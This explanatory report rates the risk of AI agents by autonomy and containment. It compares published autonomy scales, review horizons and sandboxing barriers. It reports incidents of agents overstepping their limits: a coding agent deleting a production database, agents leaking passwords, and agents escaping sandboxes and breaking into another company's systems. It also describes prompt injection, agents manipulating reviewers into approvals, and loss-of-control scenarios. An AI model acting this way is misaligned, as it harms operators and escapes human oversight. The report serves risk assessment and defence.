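# Rating the risk of AI agents by autonomy and containment

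## What is being rated, and why two factors

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as produce text. It edits files, runs programs, sends messages or moves money, then reads the result and picks its next step. How much harm it can do depends heavily on its autonomy and containment, both of which the organisation deploying it (its operator) can choose. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person prompting, approving or reviewing it. Containment is the limits outside the model on what the agent's actions can reach.

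A rating on both factors should help an operator decide whether to switch an agent on, which permissions to give it and how closely to supervise it. The operator first needs to know what each factor measures, how the two combine into one judgement of risk, and where to set the limits.

### One model, many deployments

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" and compared those of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on the model directing its own process and use of tools. The difference matters less for rating risk, because both definitions describe software that acts. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* why acting matters. A bank's credit model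 produces a number, and somebody usually has time to catch a bad one before it does harm, but an agent's mistake takes effect in the world directly.

The rating applies to a deployment, meaning one agent in one setting, with its tools, its permissions, the barriers around it and the human checks on it. A barrier is a single containment measure, such as a blocked network connection or a spending cap. The model's capability, meaning what it can do regardless of what the operator permits, is only one part of what is rated. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability and from the environment. A model that does well on every benchmark still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper gives the example of an agent that has access only to a calculator and runs all day in the background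 with nobody watching, which has high autonomy but almost no means of hurting anyone.

The calculator agent lacks reach, meaning the range of systems, records, money or people that its actions can affect. Security engineers often call this the blast radius. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the importance of the systems an agent interacts with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has authority to take. An agent with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources or copy a model's weights to another machine, while a customer service chatbot cannot, even if it runs the same model.

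Ranking uses of AI agents by autonomy alone can put them in the wrong order of risk, because a more autonomous use can have less potential for harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to grade nearly a million actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for the harm that could follow. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

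Ranking by reach alone also fails. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to base access to AI systems on how dangerous they are, starts from the observation that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks depending on how autonomously they act. It would move a system into a stricter tier because of its autonomy even if its capability scores alone would not.

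Human review could count as either autonomy or containment. Nagaraj and Lee list it under containment, alongside permission limits, rate limits and kill switches, which works for their purposes. But in a two-factor rating, an operator who adds a reviewer could then claim credit twice, once for lower autonomy and once for stronger containment. It is cleaner to count review under autonomy and keep "containment" for limits that hold without anyone watching.

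Capability also affects risk. A better model probably makes fewer careless mistakes per step, which lowers the risk, but it is also better at finding gaps in its containment, which raises the risk. Once an operator has chosen a model, its capability is fixed. The operator can still decide how long the agent runs unchecked and what it can access, so these are the two factors.

### Probability, severity and the tail

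The classic definition of risk, from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), is a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. For a coding agent, one triplet might be that it deletes a database, with a 1 in 100 chance of this happening each month and a cost of $50,000 to rebuild. Multiplying probability by severity gives $500 a month for that scenario, and adding up the results for all scenarios gives the expected harm, which is the average loss to plan for.

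A 1 in 100 chance each month of losing $50,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $50 million both average $500 a month, but a company that would recover from the smaller loss might not survive the larger one. Nagaraj and Lee treat expected harm as something an institution can budget for, and want safeguards sized for tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. In their simulation of a single agent, the loss at the 99.9th percentile was 210 times the average. They chose the inputs for illustration, so this ratio isn't a forecast for any real agent, but it shows that an operator may learn little about the worst losses from the average.

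A dollar figure hides two complications in rating the risk of AI agents. First, agents cause different kinds of harm, and there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar. Anyone who sets one is hiding a value judgement in a constant. Second, some harm is irreversible. A bank can hold money in reserve against bad loans because later money makes up for earlier losses, but money can't undo the theft of a dataset.

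Anthropic's study found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This is mostly reassuring, since the category includes actions like emailing a customer. But it still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and Anthropic warns that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

The numbers in a rating also come in two kinds. The number of steps an agent takes between human checks is on a ratio scale, so 500 steps is fifty times as many as 10. An autonomy level is on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, so level 4 is above level 2 but doesn't mean twice as much autonomy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* labels its five levels as ordinal. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring agents in finance, grades autonomy from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 to 10, and feeds both grades into a numerical risk model. At autonomy grade 3, a person reviews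 the action logs daily, while at grade 4, a person sees only the exceptions. Nobody has shown that this step adds as much risk as the step from grade 1 to grade 2, so doing arithmetic on the grades means making an unstated assumption about how the two steps compare.

### A coding agent in four settings

Suppose a company has an agent that fixes bugs in its code repositories. This is a typical use of agents, since software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled. The company can choose between two levels of autonomy, with a person reviewing the work after every 10 consequential steps or after every 500. The number of consequential steps between human checks is the review horizon, written T. The company can also choose between two kinds of containment. The agent can work on an isolated machine without network access, or through a developer's account with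 network access and production credentials, which are the passwords and keys to the live systems that customers use.

Long and short horizons both occur in practice. By default, Anthropic's coding agent asks for approval of every action. Newer users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5%, so they were still paying attention. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

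In the first case, the agent works on a copy of the repository on an isolated machine, and a person reviews its work every ten steps. The agent may misread the bug, break the tests or wipe the whole copy, but within ten steps the reviewer notices, throws the copy away and starts again. The company loses a few minutes. Only the fix leaves the machine. If it contains a security hole that the reviewer misses, the hole ends up in the company's product. Isolation doesn't prevent that, but a hole is easier to catch when there are only ten steps' worth of changes to read.

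An agent that takes 500 steps on the same isolated machine leaves much more for a reviewer to read. A wrong assumption at step 20 can affect the next 480 steps, and a tired reviewer may approve a large change that looks plausible. The company could waste computing time and end up with bad code. That harm is still modest, *provided the isolation holds*, but a longer run gives the agent more chances to find a gap. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment built to keep it away from outside systems. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Until someone has tested a machine's isolation, calling it "isolated" only describes what the engineers intended.

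If the agent has the developer's account and is still reviewed every 10 steps, the short horizon helps much less than one might hope, because a single step can do the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent was working on a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, a small firm whose software serves car rental companies. It hit a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to get past it. The volume held the firm's production database, and the deletion took about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A review after step 10 would have come too late to prevent it. The agent held an access token with full permissions, and nothing required it to confirm the deletion. The infrastructure provider later restored the data from backups, a safeguard unrelated to supervision, within 30 minutes of talking to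 the founder.

An agent can leak secrets just as fast. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read through the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. Network access also lets outsiders influence an agent. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent that reads them may follow them against its user's wishes. Bengio and colleagues describe this attack as particularly hard to defend against.

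An agent with the developer's account and a 500-step horizon has all of these problems, and they have time to grow. If the agent deletes the wrong volume at step 30, it has 470 steps left to attempt repairs, which may overwrite the logs a person would need to undo the damage. It can use passwords it finds to enter other systems. Faulty code goes out to customers, and later fixes build on it. If an attacker's hidden instructions take hold early, the attacker controls a working account for hours. By the end of a run, the agent's reach can be much wider than what the operator wrote down at the start, because that record leaves out old permissions everyone has forgotten.

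The four settings call for different safeguards, even though the model and the list of bugs are the same in each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisations, reaches the same general conclusion about controls, which is that an operator may reasonably accept a higher failure rate where potential harm is minor, but needs more controls where the stakes are high, both to make failures rarer and to limit their impact.

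### From deleted data to loss of control

Nagaraj and Lee name outages, data loss and weakened security as the harms to track for agents that write code. These harms can ruin a business, but they are roughly limited by what the agent's account can access. The ordinary remedies are to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and restore what can be restored, and these usually work.

The most severe case is an agent, or a great many agents, acting at scale outside the operator's control. This belongs under catastrophic risk because all of those remedies depend on somebody still being able to stop the agent. If nobody can, losses can exceed what the operator owns, because the agent can go on to acquire access and computing power that belong to other people. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely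 costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent would cause harm only if it had sufficient capability, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that provided the opportunity. An ordinary operator has little influence over a model's capability or tendencies, but largely creates the opportunity by giving the agent autonomy and containing it weakly.

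In February 2026 the same report judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. That judgement is now at least partly out of date. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, that July, the company's models left their isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems over several days, without any human directing them to. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The company regained control, so the incident does not meet the definition of loss of control. But it makes the sceptics' argument that agents lack the necessary capabilities much harder to defend.

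A bug-fixing agent at a car rental software firm is very unlikely to have an opportunity to cause serious harm. The same agent would already have that opportunity if it could take 500 unreviewed steps in the code that trains new AI models and had credentials for the computers those models run on.

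## Published scales of agent autonomy compared

The company with the bug-fixing agent could state its review horizon as a number of steps, 10 or 500. Most published scales of autonomy instead sort agents into levels, usually five or six, by what the agent does and what a person still does. An operator who wants an autonomy grade has to pick a scale, and the choice matters because the same agent can be level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another.

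### Older scales for undersea robots and cars

Engineers graded autonomy long before there were AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment in the 1970s. At level 1, a person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7, it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Many later scales also distinguish between requiring a person to approve an action and only allowing them to stop it.

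Parasuraman and colleagues later refined this scale by grading each of a system's functions separately, so it could score high for gathering information and low for acting on that information.

The best-known scale is SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for driving automation, which has six levels. Level 0 has no automation, and level 1 helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 the car controls both, but the driver must stay engaged and watch the road at all times (Reavis, 2026, *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*). At level 3 the car drives itself, and the driver takes over when it requests help. A level 4 car handles its own failures, and a level 5 car does so everywhere.

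*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these levels by who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and how restricted the surroundings are. SAE calls the surroundings the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A claim to level 4 is incomplete unless it specifies this domain. For example, a shuttle that drives itself around a mapped campus in dry weather is at level 4 there, but it has no level on an icy mountain road because nobody designed it for those conditions.

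An AI agent's autonomy level could also be tied to a domain, meaning the conditions under which the level applies. For example, a company could declare that its bug-fixing agent runs at a given level on a copy of the repository, on an isolated machine without network access. If somebody then gave the agent a developer's account, the declared level would no longer apply. Scales for AI agents have followed SAE's numbering more closely than its practice of tying levels to a domain.

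### Five levels by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's developers designed it to work without its user, so each of their five levels is a role for the user. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- At level 1 the user is an **operator**. The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. It takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves.
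- At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take control of the agent's part at any moment.
- At level 3 the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and does most of the work, and comes to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit its output directly.
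- At level 4 the user is an **approver**. The agent involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. The user can specify those actions beforehand.
- At level 5 the user is an **observer**, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but has no other influence.

Each level requires the developer to build a control. Level 2 needs a way to hand control back and forth, for instance, and level 4 needs approval requests with conditions the user can adjust. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their examples at level 5 were two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist.

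This scale has become popular. The TrustX framework adopts it unchanged. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts it and adds five separate levels of "agency", meaning an agent's operational reach. The paper counts reversibility as part of agency, because whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and the effort needed to roll it back, not on who authorised it. This fits a two-factor rating well, since requiring a person to approve a deletion affects the agent's autonomy but doesn't make the deletion easier to reverse.

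### The OECD, Google DeepMind and others

The OECD's (2021) framework for classifying AI systems has four degrees of "action autonomy". With no action autonomy, the system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. With low autonomy, it acts only if a person approves, which the OECD calls having a human in the loop. With medium autonomy, it acts unless a person steps in (on the loop), and with high autonomy it acts without any human involvement (out of the loop). In one worked example, the OECD (2022) rates a bank's credit-scoring system as medium.

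These degrees are easy to apply to a system that takes one kind of action, but an agent takes many kinds, and their degrees may differ. A coding agent might read files freely (high), report its edits afterwards (medium) and wait for permission before deleting anything (low).

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed levels of performance and generality for artificial general intelligence, and a separate scale of autonomy. At level 0 of the autonomy scale, a person does everything. At higher levels, the AI is a tool (1), a consultant that contributes when a person invokes it (2), an equal collaborator (3), an expert that leads the work with guidance from a person (4) and a fully autonomous "agent" (5).

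The scales' terms are easy to confuse. The "consultant" is the AI at DeepMind's level 2 but the user at Feng and colleagues' level 3. Lassiter and Bent point out that most software now sold as an agent wouldn't reach the level DeepMind calls "agent". DeepMind's scale also serves a different purpose. The risks that Morris and colleagues attach to its levels include over-reliance at level 1, targeted manipulation at level 2 and mass displacement of workers at level 4. These are harms to society from a way of using AI, and they would be little help to a company deciding whether its agent may access a database.

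*Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Nature*, 2026) adapts SAE's levels to AI agents. Autonomy is one of the framework's four dimensions, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy levels depend on how much the agent can do by itself: one automated task at level 1, a range of tasks at level 2, most tasks at level 3, all tasks in certain circumstances at level 4, and all tasks without oversight at level 5. SAE's domain is kept only as the "certain circumstances" of level 4.

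Reavis, who heads an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, also models his scale on SAE's. At level 0 the system only informs people. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a plan or a batch of actions. At level 3 the agent decides for itself within set boundaries and escalates anything beyond them. For example, it might be allowed to modify configuration files but not delete them, or to approve expenses up to $1,000. At level 4 people watch for anomalies across a broad scope, and at level 5 the agent sets its own goals. Reavis thinks no business should deploy level 5 today.

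Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes six levels for coding agents. At level 0, the agent suggests edits; at level 1, it takes supervised actions; at level 2, it carries out bounded tasks; and at level 3, it pursues a measurable goal. At level 4, many agents work in parallel, and at level 5, a manager agent dispatches worker agents and calls a person only for exceptions. Osmani acknowledges that a single scale conflates how independently one agent works with how many agents a person can coordinate, and recommends grading these separately.

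Some scales measure mostly capability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies a six-level scale by Mirsky, on which a level 2 agent carries out well-defined subtasks by itself, while a level 3 agent also recognises when it can't handle a situation and hands over to a person. The agents in that study sent email, ran commands and managed files unaided, but they stayed at level 2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. This ordering is backwards for rating risk, because of two agents with the same permissions, the one that can't tell when to stop is more dangerous but gets the lower level. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) ties autonomy even more closely to capability, defining it as the complexity of the tasks an agent can reliably handle without help.

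Other definitions add variables. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) assigns an agent a higher level as users give it less input and developers write less of the code that controls it. *Data Agents* (2026) covers only data work, with six levels that track how responsibility moves from people to software.

### The coding agent on each scale

The table shows where the coding agent's two autonomy settings fall on the main scales, assuming that the agent plans its own fix and the reviewer can send the work back.

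| Scale | Levels | What changes between levels | What else is mixed in | Review every 10 steps | Review every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | Who decides, who approves, what the person learns | Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| SAE J3016 (by analogy) | 6 | Who acts, who watches, who takes over | Environment, some capability | About 3 | 4 at most, in a stated domain |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | Who plans, who decides, who approves | Nothing, by design | 3 | 3 or 4 |
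| OECD | 4 | Who approves | Nothing | Medium | Medium or high |
| Morris and colleagues | 6 | Who leads the work | Some capability | 4 | 4 |
| *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* | 5 | How many tasks the agent does alone | Capability and environment | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Reavis | 6 | Who approves, how much at a time, who sets goals | Environment, from level 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Osmani | 6 | Who approves, what ends a run, who starts it | Number of agents | 2 | 2 or 3 |
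| Mirsky, in *Agents of Chaos* | 6 | Which tasks the agent does alone | Capability | 2 | 2 |

None of these scales grades how long an agent runs between checks, so several give the same level to an agent reviewed after 10 steps and one reviewed after 500. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent acts first and reports afterwards in both cases. Feng and colleagues grade what the user does, and a reviewer who reads the work and requests changes is a consultant in both settings. One could argue for level 4 in the longer run, because a person facing 500 steps of changes can do little except approve or reject them. Under the OECD's definitions, neither setting counts as low autonomy, since the agent doesn't wait for approval before acting, and the longer run is medium or high depending on whether anyone could stop it partway.

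Reavis's scale separates the two settings most clearly, but partly because its levels also reflect containment. Reviewing ten steps at a time is roughly batch approval, which is level 2. The 500-step run would be level 3 on the isolated machine, where enforced boundaries limit the agent, and level 4 with the developer's account, even though the reviewer does the same job in both cases. An operator who combined this grade with a separate containment score would therefore penalise weak containment twice.

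SAE's approach also depends on the agent's surroundings, but makes this explicit. On the isolated machine, the long run might qualify for level 4 if the agent could recover from its own failures. With the developer's account, the company would first have to list everything the account can access, which few companies could do.

The same level number can also mean different degrees of autonomy on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, required each product to have at least "intermediate" autonomy. That is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and the survey treats it as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A policy that permits agents "up to level 3" therefore means little unless it names the scale, and it should also state the review horizon.

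### How far autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability and environment. Their own illustration, in which the same model with the same tools fills all five roles, gives this premise some support.

Usage data also give some support to the view that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability. Anthropic found that the longest runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, lengthened smoothly across model releases. If autonomy simply followed capability, they should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic also compared run lengths with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, but almost all actual runs lasted less than an hour. The figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a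 person would need and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. Still, Anthropic concluded that people were giving models less latitude than the models could handle.

The premise is weaker at the higher levels. An agent that consults its user has to know when a question is worth asking. An agent that seeks approval for consequential actions has to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. If a model can't tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one, an agent designed for level 4 will behave like a level 5 agent when approval matters most.

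A model also affects its own autonomy by how often it stops to ask the user for input. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. A new model that stopped less often would run for longer between human inputs, even with the same settings. Anthropic seems right to describe autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

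*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades an agent's capability on one scale and the autonomy its operator allows on another. Capability informs the allowed level but does not determine it. An operator can always allow less autonomy than the model could manage, but cannot make the model exercise judgement it lacks.

Autonomy is a design choice in that an operator can set a ceiling on it, provided something enforces the ceiling. Instructing the model to ask before deleting files doesn't enforce one, because the model may not comply. Reavis wants an approval gate, which is software that intercepts each proposed action and forwards it only after a person has agreed. A ceiling enforced this way doesn't depend on how well the model judges the situation.

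### Hard cases

Suppose the developer supervising the coding agent must approve every action, and clicks "yes" within a second each time. Formally, the agent has low action autonomy under the OECD's scheme and is at level 1 on Reavis's scale. In practice no person is deciding anything, which is closer to the OECD's high autonomy. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber stamping. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. If a level 4 agent on their scale needs only one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, they observe, the risks are similar.

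Osmani attributes the habit to approval fatigue, since every request feels the same whatever it is for. Tired users may then grant much broader permissions than the work needs, just to stop the requests.

For the review horizon, a check should count only if the reviewer has enough time and information to refuse. An operator can partly judge this from the approval log. A median of one second per approval is strong evidence that the checks should not count. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be proposing sensible actions, and even attentive reviewers miss errors.

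Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, but some agents have no such person. On the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, a new email or a database change can start an agent, which then works without human involvement. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

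Reavis reserves level 5 for agents that choose their own goals, which is far from responding to a trigger that a person configured. But with such triggers, a review horizon measured per run can understate the risk. If each new bug report starts the coding agent, and every run stops for review after 10 steps, then 40 reports overnight will lead to 400 steps before anyone gets to work. The horizon that matters for risk is 400, so the operator should add up the steps across all runs since the last human check.

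In Feng and colleagues' definition, a user can be a person or another AI. A worker agent that gets its approvals from a manager agent is therefore at level 4, even if no human looks at its work. Osmani describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's Codex, which has a feature that passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. A reviewer agent may well catch mistakes, but it isn't a human check, so it shouldn't shorten the horizon.

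Cihon and colleagues ran into a related problem when they looked for human involvement in software. An agent may interact with a person while running many subagents that don't, and a rater who notices the human involvement may overlook those subagents. Two of the ten applications they studied, Dream Team and GraphRAG, had one subagent that required a human and others that ran unsupervised. Running time is also misleading, because subagents working in parallel can do more unreviewed work in a shorter run. The safest count includes every consequential step by every subagent.

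### Assigning a level from documents

The simplest way to assign a level is to read what the developer has published. Staufer and colleagues did this for their index of 30 products available by the end of 2025. Seven of them filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in total, from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. Each took certain kinds of field across all the products, and at least one other author reviewed every entry. They ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

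The survey used Feng and colleagues' levels and found large differences between types of product. Chat assistants mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and waited for the user after each set of actions. Browser agents ran at levels 4 to 5, and two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. Business platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a person designed an agent and often at levels 3 to 5 once that agent was running. Feng and colleagues had illustrated the highest levels with research systems in mid-2025, but products at those levels were on sale by the end of that year.

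One product could span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and warn that its users may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential actions. They also found that 20 of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that could run autonomously documented none. Feng and colleagues require only an off switch at level 5, so those four products either lacked this minimum or did not document it.

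Feng and colleagues would replace this sort of reading with **autonomy certificates**. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. An independent body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would require renewal. Much like SAE's operational design domain, this limits a tested level to the setup that was tested.

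In the proposed test, called an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise a standby user helps, first only with approvals, as at level 4, then with advice, and then with progressively more until the agent reaches the threshold. This could take five rounds for a level 1 agent, although testers can save time by starting at their best guess of the agent's level.

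This test is hard to reconcile with the premise that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose two agents never ask permission for anything, but one has a strong model and the other a weak one. The strong agent passes alone and gets level 5, while the weak agent passes only with help and gets level 3 or 4. Both would act without supervision, but the certificate would show a lower level for the one more likely to cause problems. A certificate meant for risk rating should instead record how far the agent goes when nobody responds to it.

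### Assigning a level from code

Cihon and colleagues read the source code of applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the software organises the agents' interactions, whether a human is in the loop, and how well people can observe the system.

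Each score depends on particular settings. In AutoGen, for example, a parameter controls human input. "Always" makes the agent seek input after every step and gives the lower score, "terminate" gives the middle score, and "never" gives the higher one. Inspecting these settings takes few resources, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment because nobody has to run it.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven got the higher autonomy score for human involvement because their agents never consulted the user, and seven got the higher score for environment. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed fairly well about orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), but poorly about which actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers add custom tools that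 are hard to trace. Ten applications are too few to generalize much about agents.

The method has two drawbacks for a joint rating. First, it counts environment towards the autonomy score, so moving the coding agent from a developer's account to a locked-down container would lower that score even with the same reviewer. Second, the scores are coarse. AutoGen lets a developer cap an agent's consecutive replies, which is close to a review horizon, but the method gives any cap above one the middle score, whether the cap is 10 or 500. An operator could easily fix this by recording the cap itself.

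Code also can't show what users do. An agent set to "always" seek human input may continue after a delay if its developer has enabled automatic replies. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't tell from the code whether the people overseeing an agent were competent to judge what they saw.

### Assigning a level from usage

Osmani suggests three measures that a company running an agent can track: the mean time between human interventions, the share of actions approved automatically, and the number of agent actions per human instruction. The last is the closest to a review horizon.

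Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how many actions Claude Code took per human prompt in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The average was around 10, and some prompts led to more than 100. A classifier also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

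The running example's 10-step setting is therefore ordinary, and its 500-step setting is far outside typical interactive use. The typical horizon is probably shorter than 10 steps, because the actions counted include reading files, while a review horizon counts only consequential steps. However, the study leaves out sessions that run without a person present. Anthropic calls these a substantial share of activity, and they probably have the longest horizons.

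Prompts from novices set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for prompts from experts. The same product with the same settings can therefore have a horizon more than twice as long for one user as for another.

Anthropic's earlier study covered a wider range of agents, from thousands of customers, but in less depth, because it could examine only single actions and not link them into sessions. Its autonomy scores from 1 to 10 had no fixed criteria for each number, and Anthropic recommends using them only for comparisons. The study found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because manual checks found that the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

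### Where declared and observed autonomy part

An agent's documented autonomy can be far lower than its autonomy in use. Staufer and colleagues record from public documents that command-line coding agents require explicit confirmation before they edit files or run commands. A rater relying on that would put such an agent near the bottom of most scales. But experienced users of Claude Code often turn on full automatic approval, which makes that rating too low for those sessions.

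An autonomy rating can also be too high, because users still interrupt an agent that needs no approval, and the agent may stop on its own. Anthropic's own staff still intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

Reavis leaves open how an auditor would verify that a system operates at its claimed level. The review horizon, at least, is fairly simple to check. If the company declares that a person reviews the coding agent every 10 steps, its logs should contain no stretch of more than 10 consequential steps without a review. The longest stretch is more informative than the average because the agent can do serious damage in a single long unreviewed run. If the logs contain a run of 200, the company should rate the deployment at 200 until it has found out why the limit didn't hold.

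## What strength of containment consists of

Containment consists of several barriers that serve different purposes and can fail separately. It therefore has no single measure like the review horizon, a number that expresses much of an agent's autonomy and that an operator can check against the logs.

A barrier can prevent an action, limit how far its effects reach, detect it in time to stop it, or make it reversible. Suppose the coding agent tries to delete the company's databases. If its account doesn't have permission to delete, the attempt fails. If it runs on a machine with no connection to the live systems, the loss is limited to a local copy. An alarm that suspends the agent after the first deletion saves the remaining databases, and a backup lets the company restore the one it lost.

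### Preventing an action

The simplest way to prevent an action is to withhold the tool or permission it needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three file settings in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. Under the last setting, a request to delete a file fails regardless of why the agent made it.

*Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, Microsoft, 2026) describes similar rules for the Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete anything.

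A block works only if it covers every route to the same effect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states this condition as "all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that every action that matters has to pass through the check. Disabling a "delete" button, for example, does not prevent deletion if the agent can also delete by running commands.

### Limiting reach

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel the agent's programs use.

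A **process sandbox** runs the agent on the computer's ordinary kernel, which enforces extra rules for the agent's programs. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections by default.

A **container** also shares the computer's kernel but gives the agent a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, namespaces give a group of programs its own list of running processes, network connections and file system, while control groups cap its memory and processor time. Teaching slides from UT Austin call a container "a bundle of mechanisms, not a magic security property". They compare two ways of starting a container with the same software. The first gives the container access to the host computer's entire file system. The second removes network access, makes the file system read-only and caps memory at 1 GB.

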